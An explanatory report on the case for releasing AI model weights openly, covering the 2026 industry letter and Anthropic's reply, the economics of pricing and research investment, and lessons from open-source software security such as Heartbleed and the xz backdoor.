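# Arguments for Releasing AI Model Weights Openly, and the Evidence for Them

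## Open weights and the case made for them

A finished AI language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. A fairly short program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a unit of text, about a short word). The expensive part is training, in which the developer adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. This costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Afterwards, the weights are a file, and the developer has to decide who gets a copy.

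An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a chat application or an API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a model on someone else's machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and APIs, to APIs that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). Downloadable weights come next, followed by weights published together with the training data and code.

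Supporters of open release say it lowers prices, speeds up innovation and science, protects privacy, frees users from dependence on a supplier and makes AI safer. Critics mostly accept the first few of these claims and dispute the last.

### What a user can do with the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can run it on a private machine, without an internet connection and without sending documents elsewhere. An API user has to send the text to someone else's computers. Having the weights also lets a researcher record the intermediate numbers the model computes, or alter some of them to see how the answer changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that some research on how models work internally needs this access, which APIs alone do not give.

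Open weights also let users change the model. OpenAI and some other closed developers sell fine-tuning through an API, but the developer picks the method and the result stays on the developer's servers. A user with the weights can fine-tune the model in any way, remove parts of it, or compress it to fit a smaller machine, and (if the licence allows) publish the result as a derived model. Copying matters commercially because several hosts (companies that run a model on their own machines and sell access to it) can offer the same model. A user can also keep a downloaded copy and use it for as long as they have hardware to run it, whereas a model behind an API can change or vanish. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that US export controls forced Anthropic, a developer of closed models, to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in 2026.

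The drawback of this permanence is that a developer cannot undo a release, though it can still open a closed model later. Tse and colleagues therefore describe releases as "one-directional." Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers post weights, can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but private copies survive and anyone can post them again. The maker of a closed model can also fix a fault once for everybody, whereas users of an open-weight model have to choose to install the new version. They can also remove its safeguards, the training and filters that should stop a model from helping with harm.

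People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James argues that weights alone let people use a model but only partly study or modify it, because the reasons for an output may lie in the training data. She gives the example of Olmo, for which the developer, Ai2, published everything. Researchers added new facts to Olmo's training data and tracked how the model memorised and forgot them, which nobody could do with the weights alone. Few developers publish this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Initiative's definition requires.

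Some licences further restrict how released weights can be used. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build Olmo, divides licences into permissive ones, such as DeepSeek's, and custom ones with conditions. The licence of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, requires companies that sell access to it to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. This matters for the argument from competition, because the companies most able to undercut one another are above that threshold.

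As of early December 2026, the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, about three months behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, about six months behind. The Chinese lead is fairly recent. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models begins in 2023 with Meta's LLaMA, but nine of its ten entries from 2025 onward are Chinese. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

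### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. According to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of building it by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) from Anthropic's Fable 5. The Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions, and the press reported that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models.

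Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, answered on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter is the most compact statement of the case for open weights. The signers argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training one or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". They expect competition among developers to spread to chips, cloud services and applications, and to lower costs. They also want customers to hold their own data and avoid being locked into one provider.

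On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. On safety, they say closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They add that a broad community can examine open models and develop safeguards. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to leave ordinary distillation alone.

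The signers cite no figures or studies. Their only evidence is a historical comparison with open-source software. They never mention China, although Chinese models were the ones under threat.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign. His reply of 27 July, on Anthropic's website, begins by denying that the company ever advocated a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. His main fear is an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, a risk he thinks is the same whether or not the weights are public. His second is that models will be misused for cyber or biological attacks, or will not reliably do what their makers intend. He thinks open weights may carry more of this second kind of risk than closed ones.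 But he sees no use in banning American businesses from using them, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He instead supports keeping advanced chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei accepts the letter's claims about access and customer control, and its claim about competition "at least for some use cases". He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. But "necessarily" is his word, and the signers wrote that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test models, so the two positions are closer than the quarrel made them seem.

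The signers and Amodei differ on who has to produce evidence, and when. The signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. The difference would be modest for a product that its maker could recall, but a developer cannot withdraw released weights if harm shows up later. That favours testing first, at least for models that could plausibly do serious damage. How many models that covers depends on how capable they become.

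### Who stands to gain

Nearly everyone in this argument has a financial stake in it. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who led the letter, told Axios, "Free AI should be great for hardware" (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds a defensive motive, which is that if many companies train and run models, none of them may grow strong enough to design its own chips. Microsoft rents out computing power through its Azure cloud, and The Decoder treated its support for the letter as a way to sell more of that computing power. Replit builds products on other companies' models and would like them to be cheaper, as its president told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Meta has interests on both sides. In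 October it released a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, sums up the pair as "one model to sell and one to give away".

The list of signers grew to more than 270, by Microsoft's count. Google and OpenAI signed the longer version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Both mostly sell closed models, so they seem to be arguing against their own commercial interests, though this is doubtful for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models days before it signed. Forlini suspects that OpenAI may mainly fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

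Anthropic has an equally clear financial stake. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and in October it filed its *Form S-1* (2026) to sell shares to the public. Cheap models of similar quality could limit what it can charge. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, say that scrutiny of open weights could become regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that entrench the largest companies. However, Amodei opposes the ban that would have shielded Anthropic most directly, though his measures on chips and distillation would also slow the Chinese developers behind most of the leading open-weight models.

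Academics also have a stake in open models. Artzi, a Cornell professor who discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. Tse and colleagues wrote one of the fullest lists of benefits jointly with staff of Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models.

None of this makes a claim false, but it does make a concession stronger evidence than an endorsement. The signers concede that released weights cannot be recalled, and Amodei concedes much of the economic case. The table lists the main arguments, and its last column shows the closed service that comes closest to providing the same thing.

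| Argument | What supporters claim | Who would benefit | Nearest closed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and competition | Hosts compete to sell the same model, and closed developers have to respond | Buyers of AI, hosts, chip makers | A lower price |
| Innovation | Companies build on a finished model without paying to train one | Start-ups and their investors, application makers | Cheap API access with few limits on use |
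| Science | Researchers can study a model's internals and repeat one another's work on identical weights | Universities, small laboratories | Deep research access to a fixed version |
| Outside scrutiny | People independent of the developer can check its claims and look for hidden faults | Users, regulators, safety researchers | Auditors inside the company who are free to publish |
| Privacy | Sensitive data stays on the user's own machines | Hospitals, governments, individuals, hardware sellers | A contract against storing data, or a closed model on the customer's premises |
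| Adaptation | Users can fit a model to a language, a profession or a set of values | Speakers of smaller languages, specialists | Fine-tuning through an API |
| Independence | No supplier can withdraw the model, alter it or raise its price | Business customers, governments without a leading developer | A long guarantee of one version at a fixed price |
| Cyber defence | Defenders can run and modify capable models on their own systems | Security teams and the companies that serve them | Special access for vetted defenders |
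| Spread of power | More people and countries have a say in how AI develops | Smaller countries, rival developers | None that is close; regulation of the few large developers is a partial substitute |

### What would count as evidence

These claims require different kinds of evidence. To show that open weights lower prices, one has to estimate what prices would have been without them. But a single example is enough to show that a hospital can keep patient records in-house while using an open model.

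Economic theory can explain how an effect would arise, and sometimes why it could go either way, for instance if cheap copies discourage investment in future models. It cannot establish how large the effect is, or whether real companies behave as the theory assumes. Historical cases show outcomes over decades, but they apply to model weights only by analogy. The favourite analogy, open-source software, is weak in one respect. As Artzi notes, such software depends on contributed labour, while training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy.

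Market and usage records show what people did rather than what they say they would do. But they can't fully measure the use of open models, because a model on a private machine leaves no public trace after the download, and a downloaded model may never be used. The records also rarely show what caused a change. An event study, which compares prices or usage just before and just after a release, comes closer, provided nothing else important happened that week.

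Experiments provide the best evidence of cause and effect. A researcher can plant a fault in a model and count how often inspectors find it with and without access to the weights. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and a result on last year's small model may not apply to this year's large one. Surveys can ask about motives, such as whether companies choose open weights because they fear dependence, but people don't always act on the intentions they report, and the results may depend on who paid for the survey. Case reports prove that something is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is, because failures are seldom written up and the author is often the vendor.

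Good evidence that open weights provide a benefit may not support releasing them, because a closed model offered on better terms might provide the same benefit without an irreversible release. If a clinic's only worry is that a developer will store its records, a contract with an audit might be enough. If a researcher needs to read a model's internal numbers, a closed developer could allow that under supervision. An argument for publishing weights is strong to the extent that no such arrangement would provide the same benefit, and weaker where one already exists or would be easy to offer.

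A closed developer may offer good terms only because customers could otherwise leave for an open-weight model. If so, openness deserves some of the credit for the benefits that closed services deliver. A bankruptcy or a government order can also void a developer's contract, whereas a model stored on the customer's own disk does not depend on anyone keeping a promise. But many organisations lack the hardware for the largest open-weight models and rent them from a host. Their data is then stored on another company's machines under that company's contract, as it would be with a closed model, though they can still take the same model to another host.

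## Economic theory on prices, investment and why firms give weights away

Proponents argue that open weights lower prices because customers can switch hosts and keep using the same model. Hosts can differ in price, speed and reliability but not in the model itself, and only the developer has training costs to recover.

Suppose a host rents a server for $20 an hour, and the server produces 10,000 tokens a second across all customers. That is 36 million tokens an hour, or about $0.56 per million. If the host charges $3 per million, a second host can rent the same kind of server, charge $2 and still make money, and a third can charge $1. The undercutting stops when the price just covers the server, the staff and a normal profit. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes this limit for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. No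 single vendor could set the model's price, which was bounded by the cost of renting chips.

The $0.56 figure applies only to a server that is always busy. A server running at a fifth of its capacity, perhaps because the host has too few customers, costs $2.78 per million tokens, which leaves little profit from undercutting a price of $3. So the mechanism works best for popular models, which can keep several hosts' servers busy.

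The effect on closed models is indirect. If a task costs $1 with an open-weight model, and a closed model saves the buyer $2 in corrections, the closed developer can charge a new customer at most $3. Existing customers may pay somewhat more, because switching takes work. The $2 saving shrinks as open-weight models improve. Taboga adds that most customers buy a whole service, with tools, support and a company they can hold liable, and a file of weights includes none of these. Prices also need to be compared per task. Kimi K3's price per token was roughly half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used so many more tokens that it saved only 29% on a standard set of tests.

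Two things can keep the price well above $0.56. One is a shortage of chips. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, the analyst Ben Thompson points out that free weights remove the cost of research but not the cost of running the model. In a commodity market, he explains, the price is set by the costs of the most expensive supplier that buyers still need. In his example, three suppliers can each make ten units, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 per unit. If buyers want 25 units, all three suppliers charge $20, and the one with the lowest costs earns $10 per unit. Thompson thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably have some of the lowest costs among suppliers of frontier-quality output, and that they charge high prices mainly because computing power is scarce. If he is right, they could cut prices substantially and stay profitable.

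The licence can also keep prices up. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnected notes that this was new; earlier Kimi licences asked large users only to display the model's name. A royalty of $1 per million tokens would raise the price floor in the server example to $1.56, however many hosts competed. Willison (2026) found seven hosts offering K3 when the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Royalties could explain the matching prices, but so could a shortage of chips in the first days.

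### Why firms publish weights, and why they stop

A developer that publishes weights gives up much of what it could earn by selling access to the model, so it needs another reason to release them. One is that it sells a complement, a product people use with the model, such as chips, cloud computing or applications. Cheaper models raise demand for these. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, studied major releases and found that the largest technology companies were about 20% more likely to publish a model than other for-profit developers, other things equal. Habibi theorizes that outside improvements are worth most to a firm with a moderate share of the applications that could use the model. Under this theory, a firm with few applications prefers to sell access straight away, and a firm that owned nearly all of them would gain little from outsiders' help.

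This predicts that start-ups will stay closed. An interviewee in *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) agrees, saying that for small companies "the model itself is all they have." Yet Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are not large conglomerates, publish their best models. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert argues that Chinese developers needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley, where few people would have paid for an unfamiliar model that lagged its competitors. Publishing also lets other companies serve users on their own servers. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) suggests that a widely used model may also become a standard, which makes later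 products from the same firm easier to adopt.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure these later gains. Using data from Hugging Face, they estimated that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attributed the rest to later benefits, which arise when what outsiders learn from a model improves its successor and attracts more users. But they assumed that firms chose the most profitable degree of openness, and inferred the long-run benefit from that choice. If a developer published weights by mistake or to please its government, their method would attribute that decision to long-run benefits too.

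A developer may also release weights to weaken its rivals. Thompson thinks this is part of the Chinese government's strategy, along with helping Chinese robotics and manufacturing, which would benefit from cheap models. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, doubts that this could be profitable as predatory pricing, because a firm that gives its product away would struggle to raise prices later. That is true of weights already published, but they lose value as better models come out, so a developer could win users with free models and then charge for the next one.

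Meta's behaviour in 2026 shows how quickly a firm's policy on openness can change. Meta makes most of its money from advertising and had published its Llama models since 2023, which fits the theory about complements. In April 2026 it put Muse Spark into its own apps without releasing the weights, making it Meta's first closed flagship (AI Central, *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*). In August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open source, and the open model Meta released the same day was small enough to run on a personal computer (Chan 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). By September Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it introduced the closed Muse Wonder and the weaker Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes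 up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the open model is probably the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Muse Spark Open's licence requires a separate agreement from companies with revenue above $20 million a month.

Habibi's data suggest that a quality lead is one reason developers keep a model closed. For every 10 points (on a 100-point scale) by which a new model beat the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. That pattern fits Muse Wonder but fits Muse Spark less well. Lambert ranked Muse Spark 1.1 below two open-weight models in July, so a quality lead can't be the whole explanation. Meta had also begun to sell API access, and a company that does so can lose revenue to other hosts if it releases the weights, even if its model isn't the best.

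Companies can also move back towards openness. Alibaba stopped publishing its leading models earlier in 2026, then promised in July to open Qwen3.8 Max. Thompson suspects that a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of openness prompted the reversal. An already public model restrains the price of closed models only until those models improve, after which the restraint depends on someone choosing to release a newer open model.

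### The openness trap

A government concerned that firms might stop publishing weights could consider requiring openness. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal model with two periods to show how such a rule could backfire. In the first period, an incumbent developer sells access to its AI model to a deployer, a company that adapts it into an application for end users. In the second, an entrant offers a competing AI model at a low fee. The incumbent chooses a high or low fee and sets a degree of openness, η, from zero to a maximum. Openness here covers anything that makes adaptation easier, including documentation and tools as well as weights.

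The deployer decides how much effort, Q, to put into adaptation. In the first period this costs it cQ²/(1 + η), where c is a constant and η is the incumbent's openness, so more openness means cheaper adaptation and a better application. But what the incumbent publishes also makes the entrant's AI model cheaper to adapt later, by the same factor of 1 + η. The deployer's experience with the incumbent's model protects the incumbent, because it cuts the cost of staying by a factor of 1 + kQ, where k is the strength of the learning. When both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays if kQ is at least η.

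When learning is weak, the incumbent does best to open fully, charge the high fee and let the deployer leave, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. When learning is stronger, it restricts openness to keep the deployer (Defend). When learning is stronger still, it charges the low fee and can also be fairly open, because heavy early use ties the deployer to it later (Dominate).

A rule that requires full openness removes the incumbent's reason to charge that low fee, since the deployer will leave anyway. The incumbent goes back to the high fee, and the deployer adapts less in the first period. The deployer gains in the second period because the entrant's AI model is now easier to adapt. The openness trap occurs when the early loss exceeds the later gain. The table shows solutions to the equations using Xu and colleagues' illustrative values (c = 1, revenue of 5 per unit of use, fees of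 0.5 or 2.5, maximum openness of 1.5) and a learning strength of 0.26. Welfare is the sum of all the firms' profits and the users' benefit.

| | Incumbent chooses freely | Full openness required |
|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Adaptation effort, first period | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Adaptation effort, second period | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

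The incumbent was already close to maximum openness, so the rule adds hardly any here, but the fee rises fivefold. The trap is also rare with these values. The analysis covers learning strengths up to about 0.267. The rule changes nothing below roughly 0.19, raises welfare between there and about 0.257, and lowers welfare only above that.

The result depends on several assumptions. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the AI models fixed and leave out research spending. They also assume that the deployer considers only its current profit when it chooses its effort, and that its experience with one AI model is useless with another. When they let some of that experience carry over, the trap can disappear.

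For open weights, the most important assumption is that the incumbent sets the price of access to its own AI model even at full openness. A developer that had published its weights under a permissive licence couldn't charge the high fee, because other hosts would undercut it, as in the server example. The trap is therefore more relevant to rules that force closed developers to publish tools and documentation, or to licences with royalties, than to freely usable weights. The main existing laws, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, require only documents and disclosures. The EU does exempt "open-source" models from some duties, and *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines how a developer would respond to different definitions of the term. It finds that whether a stricter definition or a bigger penalty changes what the developer releases depends on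 how good the AI model was to begin with.

### Who pays for the next frontier model

The main economic objection to open weights concerns research spending, which Xu and colleagues leave out. After Kimi K3 appeared, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball thinks open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones do, but slow the advance of the frontier, because investors won't put billions into a model that a free one will soon match. He had said in June, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that developers earn back their training costs in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink.

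Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $150 million a month, after running costs, until a free model matches it. An eight-month lead returns $1.2 billion, but a four-month lead returns only $600 million, and nobody would knowingly fund the next model on those terms. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) supports the direction of this argument with a model fitted to market data. As the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model roughly halved, the estimated pressure on closed developers from the advancing frontier about doubled. Buyers gained the equivalent of 18% to 49% of annual paid revenue, depending on the method, but the difference between what a better closed model is worth to society and what its developer earns from it grew. These figures measure incentives and don't show that any developer cut its training budget.

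Stout replies to Ball that if customers still value frontier models, they will pay for them and free substitutes are little threat, and if they switch, the premium wasn't worth paying. This overlooks that a customer may switch because a rival has cheaply copied most of an expensive advance, for instance by distillation, and the advance could still have been worth far more than it cost. Stout's stronger argument is that value can move to other products, as it did with Linux, which gives firms selling those products a reason to fund models.

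Thompson argues that the frontier developers can withstand lower prices. He expects spending on running models to grow much faster than spending on training, so a thin margin on a huge volume could still pay for research. Competition can also strengthen the incentive to invest, since a developer whose current model has a free equivalent can earn a good margin only by training a better one. Neither argument works if free equivalents appear so quickly that even the better model never recovers its cost.

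Lambert accepts Ball's mechanism but disagrees that it is bad. He expects closed developers to have less profit to reinvest and more trouble raising money, which would delay the most powerful models. He considers this a net good because society would get more time to deal with new capabilities, power would be less concentrated, and businesses could adopt AI more cheaply. Investment data can't settle the disagreement about whether delaying these models would be bad.

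So far, the evidence on the size of the effect is indirect. Taboga compared share prices around two Chinese model releases. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in January 2025 as investors reacted to DeepSeek R1, apparently because they expected developers to need fewer chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue then rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Around the release of Kimi K3, thinly traded futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8% and 5.0%, while shares in two Chinese developers of open-weight models, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%. This suggests that investors expected Kimi K3 to hurt mostly firms with little to sell besides a model. But other news moved markets in the same days, including fighting between the US and Iran, and Taboga does not claim that the releases caused the falls. Chip sales are also a poor measure of frontier research, because they include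 the chips that run existing models. They might also have grown faster without open weights.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that long-term US government bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed model release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Expectations of faster growth tend to raise yields, so the rise suggests that investors did not see open releases as bad for growth. However, yields also respond to inflation and government borrowing, and either could easily have affected them during the fifteen trading days before and after a release that the paper measures.

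Better evidence would come from the developers' own accounts. Monthly revenue and running costs for each closed model, before and after a comparable open-weight release, would show how long the model stays profitable and whether those profits cover the cost of training. Planned training budgets would show whether developers respond by spending less. Because budgets have been rising anyway, they should be compared across kinds of model with and without a strong open rival, ideally where the rival came as a surprise. Ball is right about investment if margins collapse soon after such a release and budgets then grow more slowly than in areas without a rival. Thompson and Stout are right if revenue holds up, or if developers respond to lower margins by spending more on the next model.

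## What the history of open-source software shows

Supporters of open weights rely heavily on the history of open-source software, because software companies faced free competitors long before AI developers did. Open-source software has source code (the text that programmers write) that anyone can read, change and pass on. The best-known example is Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds began in 1991 and thousands of people have since extended. It runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Open-Access AI*, 2024).

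*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* credits this success to pioneers who rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Mark Zuckerberg predicted in 2024 that open models would overtake closed ones, as Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix, an older operating system. More than two years later, open models are still some months behind, and Meta's own best model is closed. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says that 76% to 99% of commercial codebases contain open-source components. A codebase counts even if it contains only one, so this shows how widespread open-source software is but not how much it is worth.

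### What free software is worth, and who made money from it

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated how much open-source software is worth in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper sponsored by the Linux Foundation. Their two main sources, according to The Stack, were a census of the packages inside companies' applications and scans of nearly nine million websites. They counted the lines of code in each package, converted lines into hours of work with a standard formula (COCOMO II), and priced the hours at programmers' wages. Writing every package once would cost $4.15 billion. They then multiplied each package's cost by the number of companies using it, as if each company had to write its own copy, and got $8.8 trillion. Companies spent $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so without open source they would have spent roughly 3.5 times as much.

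The $8.8 trillion estimate ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion under different assumptions, according to the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*. It also leaves out operating systems, including Linux. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects more fundamentally that if open-source software vanished, someone would write it once and sell it to other companies, so they would not each have to rewrite it. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated the value under this assumption in an appendix and got $177 million, about a fifty-thousandth of the headline figure. That looks too low, since it is only 4% of what the sellers would have to spend on writing the software. The real saving is probably well above $177 million and far below $8.8 trillion.

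Whitacre's objection applies even more strongly to AI models. If a thousand companies use a model that cost $500 million to train, the method behind the $8.8 trillion estimate would value it at $500 billion, even though hardly any of them would otherwise train their own. Most would pay a closed developer. So an open-weight model is worth roughly what its users save by not paying one, plus the value they place on privacy and independence.

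Most companies that sold software survived the spread of free software, because many of them had something else to sell. Suppose a company that assembles software for customers charges $100,000 for a job and spends $50,000 on staff and $30,000 on licences. If it replaces the licensed programs with free ones, its profit rises from $20,000 to $50,000, or it can cut its price and win customers who couldn't afford $100,000. Sogeti's *Open for Business* (2025) describes IBM as an open-source evangelist with enormous closed-source interests, and HP as a seller of hardware and services that took the opportunities open source offered. Others sold support or ran the software for customers in the cloud. BetaNews' *Putting a value on open source* (2024) warns that support companies do badly if customers call them only in emergencies, and advises them to sell steady improvements in performance. Some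 vendors lost out. Sun, whose own computers and operating system competed with Linux, was losing money when Oracle bought it in 2010.

AI developers that sell complements follow the same strategy. IBM, for example, sells consulting around its open Granite models. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* therefore calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". It quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business and said in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." But Amazon, which rents out computers to run models, has since published Ergo.

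### Many eyes and equal attackers

The signers also claim that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The classic argument for this comes from Eric Raymond, in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book on how Torvalds ran Linux: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly find almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds added that the person who finds the problem is often not the one who sees the fix, and that finding it is harder. Raymond thought the work divides well among many people because testers need to talk only to a coordinator, not to one another.

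His evidence was that Linux ran for months or years without crashing. But ordinary use exposes the bugs that make a program crash, whereas a security flaw may cause no trouble until someone goes looking for it. Linux's stability is therefore weak evidence that it was secure. The people who go looking may be attackers. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* in 2002 that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He made the same argument later in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

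In Anderson's model, each bug *i* has a small chance, *Eᵢ*, of showing up in any one test, and the programmers remove it when it does. The chance that it survives *t* tests is e^(−*Eᵢt*). Adding up the remaining bugs gives the chance that the next test finds one:

*E* = Σ *Eᵢ* e^(−*Eᵢt*) ≈ *K*/*t*

*K* depends on the quality of the original code. Testers find the easy bugs first, so reliability grows only in proportion to the time spent testing. A program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs about 10,000 hours of tests.

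Now suppose the source code is closed, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software.) This slows attackers, but it also slowed the testers, whose *t* tests removed only as many bugs as *t*/λ tests with the source would have. An attacker with the source would therefore find a remaining bug with probability λ*K*/*t* per test. Without the source, an attacker is λ times less effective, so the probability is *K*/*t*, the same as for open code.

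A vendor can gain an advantage if its staff test with the source and attackers have to work without it. If *K* = 1 and λ = 5, then after 10,000 hours of staff testing an attacker would need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw if they had the source and 50,000 if they didn't. Anderson expects this advantage to fade, because outside users soon do far more testing than the staff. If those users add a million hours, the attacker needs 1.05 million hours to find a flaw in the closed program and 1.01 million in the open one.

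The result holds only if there are many independent bugs, and people find them at random and fix them immediately. Anderson discusses over a dozen ways in which reality differs from these assumptions, some of which favour openness. Programmers may write better code if strangers will read it, which lowers *K*. Companies often keep quiet about bugs until someone forces them to act. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw before publication, and the vendor spent that time arguing about which department was to blame.

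Other departures favour attackers. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which would surface once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 of them, so the chance that the defender has already fixed the attacker's bug is 0.1%. Volunteers also tend to fix the bugs that annoy them, while a hostile government can put experts to work on one dull component that nobody reads. Fixes also reach users late. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks used flaws that already had a patch.

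### Heartbleed and xz

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. One of the library's features lets a computer send a short message to another, state the message's length and get the same message back. The code didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive other contents of the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL's developers released this code in March 2012. Nobody reported the flaw until spring 2014, when a Google engineer and a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found it independently.

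The mistake was simple and anyone could have read the code, but OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Heartbleed refutes the strong form of Raymond's principle, since very few of the many people who could have checked the code did so. But it isn't evidence that closed code is safer. Later in 2014, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that was about 19 years old. Two months after OpenSSL published the Heartbleed fix, the security researcher Robert Graham still found about 300,000 vulnerable servers.

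The flaw in xz was planted deliberately. xz is a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and one overworked volunteer maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes for more than two years and gained the right to publish releases. In February 2024 this person added a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many Linux servers. A month later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. By then the backdoor had reached test editions of several Linux systems but few machines in ordinary use.

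Openness helped both the attacker and the defender in the xz case. It let a stranger, Jia Tan, become a maintainer, and it let Freund, who had nothing to do with the project, take the program apart and publish what he found. But Freund investigated because he noticed a delay, and no reader of the code had noticed anything wrong. Jia Tan had put most of the malicious code in compressed test files, which people can't read, and had left the script that activated it out of the public repository. People can't read a model's weights either, so weights are much more like those test files than like the rest of xz.

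### What AI found in open code in 2026

AI systems have now searched open-source code far more thoroughly than people ever did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May its Mythos Preview model had found an estimated 23,019 vulnerabilities in open-source software, 6,202 of them high or critical. The Cloud Security Alliance highlights a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video tool FFmpeg that more than five million automated tests had missed.

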